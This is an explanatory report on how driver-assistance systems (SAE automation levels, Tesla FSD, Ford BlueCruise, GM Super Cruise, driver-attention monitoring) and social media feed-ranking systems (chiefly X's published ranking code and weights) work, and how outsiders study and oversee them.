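# The Safety and Oversight of Driver-Assistance and Feed-Ranking Systems

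## The two kinds of system and what they have in common

Driver-assistance systems are sensors and software that do part of the driving, or step in to prevent a crash, while a human driver stays in charge. Feed-ranking systems are software that selects and orders the posts and videos a social media user sees. Both rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit the software's behaviour to large collections of recorded examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Both have also prompted long-running arguments about harm. The worries are that drivers stop paying attention once the car steers itself, and that ranking posts by predicted reactions leaves people unhappier or more hostile to each other.

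### Three kinds of automation in cars

Carmakers and taxi companies offer three kinds of system that the term "self-driving" often fails to distinguish. Crash avoidance acts only in an emergency. The automatic emergency braking in Ford's Mustang Mach-E, for instance, is designed to brake when the car is about to hit something ahead. Partial automation steers and controls speed for miles at a time, while the driver must watch the road and stay ready to act. Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. Driverless operation, as in Waymo's robotaxis, needs nobody watching the road from the driver's seat.

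Drivers also use crash avoidance and partial automation differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body funded by US insurers, points out that most drivers leave crash avoidance on all the time because they rarely notice it. They have to switch partial automation on, and most do so only occasionally.

The standard vocabulary comes from the engineering society SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels. The US road-safety regulator uses the same levels in all its publications and regulatory actions, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

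| Level | SAE's name | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises | Ford BlueCruise |
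| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Takes over when the feature asks | None in production cars |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives under all conditions | Nothing | None |

The important boundary is between Level 2 and Level 3. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, reproduces SAE's wording: up to Level 2, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. From Level 3 up, you are not driving while the feature is on, even if you are in the driver's seat.

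SAE's levels classify only automation that works on a sustained basis, and they don't measure quality or safety. Emergency braking is at Level 0, however many crashes it prevents, because it acts only for a moment. The levels also describe individual features rather than whole cars. A Mach-E on the highway may be running BlueCruise (Level 2) with emergency braking as a backup, and the same car may be at Level 0 on a side street.

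Product names are also a poor guide to a system's level of automation. Tesla calls its most advanced system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, but classes it as Level 2 (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). No Level 3 system, which would let drivers look away from the road, is currently in production for private buyers. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) reports that carmakers discontinued some small earlier rollouts and that General Motors (GM) is aiming to launch a Level 3 system in 2028.

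### What feed ranking is

A social media service has far more posts than any user will look at, so it has to decide what order to show them in. The simplest method is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. A feed-ranking system instead estimates how likely the user is to watch, like, reply to or share each candidate post, combines those estimates into a score, and generally puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

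Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all use feed ranking, and much of what it shows people may come from accounts they never chose to follow. Drivers turn BlueCruise on for a stretch of highway, whereas feed ranking on TikTok is already on when a user sees the first video.

### How widely people use them

Between 91% and 94% of new American vehicles in model year 2023 had automatic emergency braking, and more than half had lane centering, the steering component of partial automation, according to a Business Wire release about PARTS, a partnership that pools vehicle data for safety research. Older cars stay on the road for a long time, so emergency braking is much less common across all vehicles. *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026) cites an estimate that a little over 28% of registered US vehicles had it in 2023.

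Tesla's public figures on partial automation are the most detailed. FSD had 1.74 million active paying users at the end of September 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese business daily's account of the company's results (刘, 2026). More than 75% of the new Teslas delivered in North America that quarter had it, and nine EU countries had approved it. Drivers had covered nearly 12 billion miles on supervised FSD by July, according to EVwire (2026). Tesla's robotaxis had covered close to 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September.

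These counts depend heavily on who is counting and what they include. When NHTSA opened its FSD investigation in October 2025, it estimated that the inquiry covered 2.88 million vehicles. Tesla (2026) reports 1.04 million active subscriptions at the end of the preceding month. Both can be right, since NHTSA included every Tesla that has had the software, while Tesla leaves out free trials and, presumably, people who stopped paying. The number of crashes per FSD car can therefore differ by a factor of almost three, depending on which count is used.

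Feed-ranking systems reach far more people than driver-assistance systems do. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026. That figure overstates the audience for ranked feeds because it includes WhatsApp and Messenger, which people use mainly for private messages. Instagram alone reached 3 billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land.

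### Why they belong together

Driver-assistance and feed-ranking systems are worth studying together because they share four features in how companies build and run them, and each feature affects what outsiders can find out.

Both kinds of system learn their behaviour from data. GM trains its driving software on 1.2 billion miles of real driving, according to the South Korean news report *GM, 차 안 컴퓨터 성능 40배 높인다... 대형 SUV·픽업트럭까지 자율주행 확대 준비* (함, 2026). Feed-ranking software learns from the recorded reactions of its users. An inspector can't tell from the code what the driving software will do at a given junction or what the feed-ranking software will show a given teenager, so somebody has to watch the systems operate.

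Both kinds of system also change after release. PPC Land reported that Meta credited improvements to its recommendation systems for a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 10% rise on Threads, its text-based app. Carmakers can send over-the-air updates, and NHTSA's review of FSD explicitly covers any modifications Tesla makes during the review. Even a careful study may therefore describe a version that no longer exists. This matters more in some cases than in others. The two Fords in the NTSB report, for example, were 2022 models that were still running their factory software when they crashed in 2024.

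Companies that run either kind of system can also hold records that outsiders lack. A platform can log what each user saw and did, while an outside researcher sees only what appears on a screen. A carmaker may know whether partial automation was on at the moment of impact. IIHS's sister institute collects claims data from insurers of 85% of US private passenger vehicles, but those data do not include that information. The company's own records can also be incomplete. NTSB investigators found that Ford's wireless data system did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers could be slow to learn of crashes involving their own systems.

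Finally, both designs rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. NHTSA says that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times" when FSD is engaged. On a feed, the user can hide a post, mute an account, set a time limit or put the phone down. The parallel is looser here because a driver has a legal duty to supervise and can usually see the truck ahead, while a user has no such duty and cannot see the posts that the ranking left out. Both designs still raise a similar empirical question about whether people actually do the job left to them.

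The differences matter just as much for reading the evidence. A crash is a physical event with a time, a place and often a police report, and nobody disputes that it is bad. The possible effects of a feed, such as a slightly lower mood or a slightly colder view of the other party, are spread over millions of people, are hard to separate from everything else in their lives, and show up mainly in surveys. Researchers disagree about the size of these effects and sometimes about whether they are harms at all. The systems also differ in who bears the risk. All three people who died in the two Ford crashes were drivers of other vehicles, who had no say in whether BlueCruise was on.

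### Kinds of evidence

The most basic evidence is a count of bad events, but a count means little without exposure, the amount of use that produced it. FSD's paying users grew by 67% in the year to September 2026. If crashes with FSD engaged had also grown by 67%, the rate per user would have stayed the same. Miles driven are a better measure of exposure than the number of users, since one subscriber may drive ten times as far as another.

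Once researchers have rates, they can make an observational comparison between people or cars that already have the system and those that don't. These comparisons are always at risk of confounding, where some other difference between the groups produces the result. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS encountered this problem with the Nissan Rogue. Rogues with the company's partial automation had front-to-rear crash rates 62% lower than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, but the apparent benefit of the partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for it. The Rogues with partial automation were also more likely to have decent headlights, and the gap in crash rates was widest in the dark.

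A randomized experiment deals with confounding by assigning people to groups at random. If a coin toss assigns half of a large group of volunteers to a chronological feed and half to a ranked one, the two halves should be alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference between them is probably due to the feed. Platforms can run such experiments on very large numbers of users at little cost. It would be unethical to expose randomly chosen drivers to a dangerous surprise on a real highway, so driving experiments often take place in simulators or on closed tracks. GM, for example, gets volunteers in a simulator absorbed in the phone game Candy Crush and measures how many seconds they need to take back control, as St. John and Householder describe.

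Experiments on feeds often report their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average (it is the square root of the average squared distance from that average). Four people who rate their lives 4, 4, 8 and 8 out of 10 have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A change to the feed that raised every rating by 0.2 points would have an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. This would be hard to notice in any one person, but it might matter across a billion people.

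In an audit, outsiders test a system without the company's help. Audits of feeds are often test-account audits, in which researchers create artificial accounts, give them an age or a set of interests, and record what appears. Audits can reveal what a system shows under known conditions, but they reveal much less about what real users see and do not directly measure how the system affects them.

A case investigation reconstructs one event in detail. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph, with no recorded braking or steering by the driver or the car beforehand. NTSB investigators found that the driver was probably looking at the navigation display and had come to rely too much on the automation, and that the car's systems failed to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle. Crash rates could not have shown how these causes combined,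 but a single case cannot show how often they do so or how many crashes the same system prevented.

### Who oversees them

No single authority covers both kinds of system everywhere. The main bodies are these:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets US vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and can order recalls.
- The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected US crashes and issues recommendations, which it cannot enforce.
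- European vehicle-approval authorities, which are national bodies, grant the type approval that a car or system needs before sale.
- The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest services.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the UK's Online Safety Act.
- China's ministries and agencies divide the work: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles cars, and the Cyberspace Administration leads on recommendation algorithms.
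- Courts decide claims for injury and other harm, and lawsuits can also end in settlements that change a product: in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 48 US states $18 billion over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health and, as Veiga reports, to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

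## How driver-assistance systems steer, brake and watch the driver

Many times a second, partial automation software takes in new sensor data, works out a path and adjusts the steering, motor and brakes. At the same time, other software checks whether the driver is paying attention.

### One second on the highway

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph with partial automation on, and a truck 60 metres ahead is doing 60 mph. Over the next second the car covers about 31 metres and closes the gap by about 4.5. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, set out how a traditional system handles such a second, with a separate module for each job:

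1. Sensors record the scene. Depending on the car, these are cameras alone or cameras with radar and sometimes lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.
2. A localization module combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and a map to work out where the car is.
3. A perception module finds the drivable lane, recognizes the truck and estimates its position and speed.
4. A prediction module forecasts where the truck and other road users will be over the next several seconds.
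5. A planning module chooses a path and a speed. To settle 40 metres behind the truck, the car has 20 metres of gap in which to lose its extra 4.5 metres a second. The deceleration this takes is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the distance: 4.5² ÷ (2 × 20), or about 0.5 metres per second squared. Passengers would barely notice it.
6. A control module turns the plan into steering, motor and brake commands.

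The cycle then repeats. Tesla's FSD takes in a new view of its surroundings about 36 times a second, so at 70 mph the car moves less than a metre between views.

Some systems have much less to plan than others. According to NTSB investigators, BlueCruise combines two older features: adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and following distance, and lane centering, which needs visible markings on both sides of the lane. FSD also chooses lanes, turns at junctions and stops for traffic lights, according to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual.

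### Separate modules or one network

Separate modules are easier to debug. If a car brakes for a shadow, engineers can check what the perception module reported and fix that module without touching the others. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that the connections between modules are a weak point. Engineers may train perception to detect as many objects as possible, although missing a parked car across a divided highway matters far less than missing one in the lane ahead. Each module also passes on only a summary, so the planner can't recover a detail that perception left out. And engineers who write the rules by hand can't cover every unusual situation.

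An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Engineers train the whole network by evaluating its final output, which is the path or the control commands. When that output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts weights throughout the network, including those that process the raw camera images.

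In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's FSD replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. They report that version 14 is about 30 times larger than version 12 and also processes sound, so it can detect a siren before the ambulance is visible. Version 14.3.7 was the latest release in late August 2026, when Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reported a driver's near miss at a railway crossing.

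Guan and colleagues point out that many "end-to-end" systems still build an internal map of the scene, with lanes, objects and occupied space. They count as end-to-end because engineers train this map to serve the final plan. Tesla's display also shows the car's surroundings, but Tesla warns that it may not include everything FSD takes into account, so a driver can't use it to check what the software has detected.

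Nvidia's design for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network alongside a more traditional, rule-based system. A monitor switches to the rule-based system if the network's confidence drops. This should catch many errors, but the network would stay in control if it made an error with high confidence.

### Learning from recorded driving

Engineers usually start by training the network to imitate people who drive well. They feed it the images from each moment of a recorded drive and compare its proposed path with the one the person drove. In a simple version, training minimizes the average squared distance between the two paths. The network also needs to know the route, because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the driver wants to go.

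A well-known weakness of training a network to copy good drivers is that they rarely drift out of position, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. At 70 mph, a heading error of one degree moves a car sideways by about 0.55 metres every second. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so it would cross the line in under two seconds. By then the network would be working from views that were rare in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors can compound until the car leaves its route or crashes.

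Developers can add artificial examples of recovering from mistakes. They can also add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the network practises, often in simulation, and scores higher for keeping safe margins, driving smoothly and needing fewer interventions. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that this could make a system safer than the people it first copied, especially in rare situations, but acknowledge that the gains depend on well-designed scores and realistic simulation.

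The same weakness affects testing. Engineers can easily replay recorded drives and measure how closely the network's path matches the human's, but the replay never puts the car in a position that its own mistake created. Guan and colleagues therefore regard a close match as only limited evidence of safety.

### From the fleet and back again

Most driving is uneventful, so carmakers have to pick out the moments worth learning from. The recorder in Rivian's electric vehicles uploads selected events instead of whole trips. A driver's takeover is a useful flag because it shows when the software may have made a mistake, without anyone having to label the moment by hand. Engineers can also run software in "shadow mode", where it calculates what it would do while a person drives, and study the cases where its output differs from what the driver did.

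Some recordings then need labels, such as the outline of each vehicle or the position of each lane line. Tesla has automated part of this work, and its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described it in a section of his *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023). Unlike the car, labelling software can use what happened next. If a blur turns out to be a cyclist two seconds later, the software can label it as a cyclist from the first frame.

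Ford says in *Designed for Trust* (2026) that its engineers noticed drivers often took the wheel when passing a semi-truck to leave themselves more room, so BlueCruise now shifts slightly away from large trucks by itself. The data behind such changes can be fairly sparse. One of Ford's programs logs speed, position, lane width and driver alerts once a second on approved highways.

After retraining a network, engineers test it on recorded situations, compress it to fit the car's computer and send it to cars wirelessly as an over-the-air update. Ford has launched five generations of BlueCruise software since 2021.

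A software update can change which sensors a car relies on. When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it sent existing cars software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla later worked on an improved version, but as of March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Investigators may therefore be unable to determine from the date of a crash what software the car was running.

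Even with huge amounts of training data, a company may not be able to count crashes accurately. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined.

### Cameras, radar and lidar

Cameras record colour and fine detail, which the software needs to read signs, lane lines and traffic lights. They don't measure distance directly, so the software infers it from cues such as size and motion. Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the delay of the echo and speed from the change in its frequency. It works in the dark and works well in fog, but its picture is coarse. Lidar times pulses of laser light, which take about 0.4 microseconds to reach a truck 60 metres away and return. Many pulses together give a precise 3D outline, but lidar can't distinguish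 a red light from a green one, and dense fog scatters its pulses.

FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road ahead. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts this approach with the modular, sensor-heavy systems of most competitors. Tesla claims that cameras can match or beat a mix of sensors if the network has enough driving data to learn from. The main argument for using only cameras is cost. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware on a Waymo robotaxi, which has cameras, radar and lidar, costs about ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla. Rivian's newest platform for private cars falls between the two, with 11 cameras, five radars and one forward-facing lidar.

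The argument against relying on cameras alone is that the same conditions can make them all fail. Low sun can turn part of an image white. Dust and fog scatter light, reducing contrast until a grey car blends into a grey background. More training can help software interpret a faint image, but it can't restore information that never reached the sensor.

When the car's view is poor, the system needs to detect this and warn the driver early. In the FSD crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla said in April 2025 that it had eliminated the problem with glare through what it calls "direct photon counting". Even if that is right, dust and fog remain a problem because they scatter light before it reaches the camera.

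Partial automation is unsuitable for fog even when the car has radar. BlueCruise and GM's Super Cruise both need lane lines that their cameras can detect. Ford tells owners not to use BlueCruise in poor visibility and says it switches off when it can't find the lines. Radar still gives the car another way to detect a truck ahead while the driver takes over.

### Why stopped vehicles are hard

If the truck 60 metres ahead in the earlier example were standing still, the car would reach it in under two seconds without braking. Stopping in time would require a deceleration of about 8.2 metres per second squared, 16 times as much as before. To brake at a more comfortable 3 metres per second squared, the software would have to recognize the stopped truck from more than 160 metres away, where it takes up only a small part of the camera image.

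Radar has particular trouble with stopped vehicles. It can easily pick out a moving truck by its speed, but a stopped truck has the same speed as every sign, bridge and barrier along the road. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 highway miles a year and passes ten such objects per mile. If the software mistook one in 10,000 of them for a stopped vehicle, the car would brake unnecessarily ten times a year, possibly with another car close behind.

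Ford made a deliberate trade-off between these errors. Above 65 mph, the 2022 Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles, and it counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it moving. Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms and sudden braking. The owner's manual does not specifically mention the restriction.

Automatic emergency braking still operates above 65 mph, but it needs high confidence from the camera and radar together. In one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the combined system detected the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact and had too little confidence to brake. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary vehicle in similar conditions, at night and at highway speed. The driver is therefore the main protection in this situation.

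### How the car checks on the driver

Carmakers therefore need a way to keep drivers watching the road. The older method measures torque, the turning force a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise first warns the driver after 15 seconds without any torque. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and a weight on the wheel can imitate a hand.

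A gaze camera estimates attention from where the driver is looking. Super Cruise uses an infrared camera on the steering column and infrared lights in the wheel that illuminate the driver's face, according to GM TechLink's *Super Cruise Disengages or is Unavailable*. Ford's software uses the position of the head and eyes to assign each glance to a zone, such as the windshield or the center screen, and counts only glances at the windshield as attentive. The camera can lose track of a driver who wears very dark glasses or leans the seat back, according to Ford's *Why am I getting a “Watch the road” warning with BlueCruise?* The system can also count a driver as attentive who is looking at a phone held above the steering wheel, because the phone is in the same direction as the road.

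In the 2022 Mach-E, a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds gets a visual warning and a chime, though the chime comes three seconds later if they are looking at the instrument display. If they still don't look up, a continuous sound and a vibration follow. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so a driver who looks away for five seconds travels about 156 metres. Braking to a stop at 1 g, which the NTSB considers typically achievable for a car like the Mach-E on a dry, level road, takes about 56 metres, including the distance covered in the 0.2 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the total stopping distance is about 103 metres. An attentive driver who spotted a stopped truck 150 metres ahead could therefore stop with nearly 50 metres to spare, but one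 who looked away at that moment could hit it before the first warning.

The rule for resetting the timer matters as much as the timer's length. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted Ford's five-second count, so a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and back for 0.2, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time without triggering a warning. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The car must warn after three seconds of looking away, or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count.

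### Tesla, Ford and GM in 2026

The three best-known American systems combine these parts differently. GM sells Super Cruise in several brands, and the details below come partly from Buick's *How to use Super Cruise* and Chevrolet's *Troubleshooting issues with Super Cruise*. Cadillac lists lidar map data among the system's inputs, but the car's own sensors are cameras and radar.

| | Tesla FSD (Supervised) | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise |
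|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Any type of road | Hands-free on 130,000 miles of mapped US and Canadian highways | Hands-free on over 600,000 miles of mapped North American roads |
| Sensors facing the road | Cameras | Cameras and radar | Cameras and radar |
| Check on the driver | Cabin camera, plus steering force if it can't see the hands and arms | Gaze camera, plus steering force in hands-on mode | Gaze camera |
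| If the driver ignores every warning | Stops with its hazard lights on | Slows, eventually to a stop | Stops in its lane, and an adviser calls |
| Lockout afterwards | Rest of the drive, and a week after five "strikeouts" | Not specified | Until the driver restarts the car |
| Described by | Tesla | Ford, NTSB | Buick, Chevrolet |

Tesla's week-long suspension is fairly easy to avoid, though it looks like the toughest penalty. A strikeout occurs when FSD shuts off for the rest of a trip because the driver has ignored several warnings. According to Teslarati, in 2025 Tesla cut the time a driver must go without another strikeout to have one forgiven, from a week to three and a half days. A driver who strikes out every four days, or about 90 times a year, would now never reach the five strikeouts that trigger a suspension.

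The systems also respond differently when the driver steers. Steering manually cancels FSD. Super Cruise pauses its steering and resumes once the car is centered and the driver holds the wheel steady. Ford's BlueCruise stays on while the driver moves over within the lane to avoid a pothole. Ford argues that sharing control this way keeps drivers involved.

Driver-assistance systems also differ in how they handle emergency braking. On some Buick models, turning on Super Cruise also turns on emergency braking, even if the driver had switched it off. The 2022 Mach-E let drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking disabled, which left them without that backup when they were more likely to be looking elsewhere.

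## How feed-ranking systems choose what to show

Feed-ranking software first gathers a pool of candidate posts. It then scores them, filters the results, and mixes in other material such as ads.

Most of the public detail comes from X, formerly Twitter. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes X as the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in such depth. X released that code in 2023, updated it in September 2025 and published a rewritten system in 2026.

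### Gathering candidates

Scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing, so the first stage is a less demanding search for plausible posts. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, this search collected about 1,700 posts for each visit to the For You feed, X's main ranked feed. Some came from accounts the user followed, and about 35 other sources supplied posts by strangers.

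In the notes to its May release, X (2026) describes the rewritten system's two main sources of posts. One keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other turns the user's history into a list of numbers, turns each post into a list of the same length, and looks for close matches. It measures how closely two lists match by their dot product, calculated by multiplying the numbers in the same position and adding the results.

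Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for football and one for cooking. A football fan might be (0.9, 0.1), a match report (0.8, 0.2) and a recipe (0.1, 0.9). The match report scores (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74, and the recipe scores 0.18. Real lists are much longer (256 numbers in the small demonstration model that X published). Training sets the values, so a single number may not correspond to any subject a person could name.

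The software then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked or muted account.

### The ranking score

A model next estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. X's May notes list 15, including liking, replying, sharing, following the author, muting and reporting. By August there were about 60 predictions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. A few of these predictions are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend on the post.

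The ranking score is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

This example uses invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report. Post A is a pleasant photo that people like but seldom discuss, and Post B is an argument.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
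|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

Post A's score is (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) − (100 × 0.001) = 0.10. Post B's score is 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24, so it ranks first. If the company cuts the reply weight from 10 to 1, Post A ranks first.

Both cases have the same posts, user and predictions, and differ only in how much somebody decided a reply should count. The weights are a policy choice, even though they look like a technical setting, because better data can make the probabilities more accurate but can't determine what the company should aim for.

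An internal TikTok document that leaked in 2021 contained a simplified scoring formula of the same form, with terms for likes, comments, playtime and whether the user plays the video at all.

### X's actual weights

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that X published the working weights of its feed-ranking system on 13 August 2026. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234.

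People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why this is wrong. The weights multiply the predicted chance that *this* viewer will act, not a count of what other people have already done. If a viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the post loses about 0.023 points, which is what a 4.7% chance of a like would add. Reports are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the order at all. (A wave of real reports could still hurt a post by other routes, such as moderation or later training.)

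X also changes its weights for particular relationships. In July 2026 it began favouring posts from mutuals, people who follow each other, according to *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). The published code raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for a mutual's original posts, which helps posts more the likelier they are to get a reply. A post with a 2% chance of a reply gets 0.40 points from that term instead of 0.10, while a post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing.

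Only the ratios between weights affect the order, since doubling every weight would leave it unchanged. A change to one weight is therefore easy to misread on its own. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, the penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in early December. But the weight of a like also rose, to 0.708, so the penalty seems to have shrunk slightly, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

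### Adjusting, filtering and mixing

To keep one prolific author from filling the top of the feed, X reduces the score of each further post by the same author. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit a rule in which a quarter of the score stays fixed and the other three quarters halve with each further post.

The software reduces the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow to 75% of their original value. It reduces replies and reposts by the same proportion, even when they come from followed accounts, so original posts from followed accounts have an advantage. Another step spreads out posts that are too similar to each other. When a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, as with Post B's −0.03, the software moves its score into a narrow range just above zero, below every post with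 a better balance.

In the August code, the system cuts a few thousand candidates to 50 at this point and shows the user 35. It keeps the extra 15 because a separate set of visibility rules can still remove a post or hide it behind a warning. Those rules are stricter for authors the user doesn't follow, with 26 checks that don't apply to followed authors. A spam filter that catches nearly all spam will also catch some legitimate posts, and that error is worse when the user has asked to see the author. As a result, a post may reach only its author's followers.

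Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that X is testing a tool that shows people the labels that might limit the reach of their account or posts.

Ads are added last, and they can also change the order of posts. X's default method groups the ranked posts by whether an advertiser would want to appear beside them, then rearranges them so that ads appear next to suitable posts.

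### From hand-written rules to sequence models

Older ranking systems depended on features, which are facts about the user or post that engineers chose in advance. For instance, X's earlier code gave accounts a reputation score from 0 to 100 based on who followed them, and sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities.

X says its 2026 system has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The system uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, that X adapted from its sister company's language model, Grok. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word from the words before it, while X's uses the sequence of a user's past actions to predict what the user would do with each candidate post. If somebody liked three posts about marathon training and then ignored two about running shoes, a simple tally might suggest a running enthusiast.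 A sequence model can also use the order of those actions, and might predict that the interest is fading.

During scoring, the model compares each candidate with the user's history but not with the other candidates. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch, so X can reuse it. The August code stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which may be why a quick refresh often shows a similar feed.

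Language models also label posts. The 2025 code could attach 13 Grok annotations to a post, including whether it was spam or violent, a score for "slop", and its political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the political label was only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that used it for ranking. X has since added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, as quoted by Mick, predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with the reply label.

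Other companies are also moving to combine large language models (LLMs) with their recommendation systems. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors on Meta's fourth-quarter 2025 earnings call that the company was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

### What the published code leaves out

The public 2023 code included a rule that doubled the scores of paying "Blue" accounts among people who didn't follow them and quadrupled those scores among people who did. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed this out at the time. By September 2025 that rule no longer ran, and Blue status had become one of the inputs to the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell whether it raised a paying user's score, lowered it or had no effect, because the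 release did not include the model.

They found 13 such gaps in the 2025 code, where a running part of the system depended on something X had not published. All 30 ranking weights were set to 0.0, and the real values were stored elsewhere. A reader could learn that X predicted replies but not whether it ranked posts higher for them. The release also did not define what Grok should count as "spam" or "low quality".

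X's 2026 releases filled some of these gaps. The May release included a small trained model that outsiders can run, and the August release added the weights and the visibility rules. But the shift to a transformer makes the code less informative. Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, called the newer code less transparent than it first appears. If the model favours one group of accounts, that bias may be contained in millions of numbers set during training, with no line of code that shows it. Outsiders would have to find the bias by running the full model on matched posts.

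Some settings are also still missing. Mick found the labels for reply-fishing and the code that looks them up, but not the final setting that would deduct the points, and could only guess that it was on.

Readers also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check it against the live system. That check would be more useful than the release of more code.

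### Signals other than engagement

Engagement is a convenient signal because users produce it constantly without being asked, but it is ambiguous. Someone may reply to a post because it was useful or because it made them furious. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest. Companies have a few ways to find out what people actually want.

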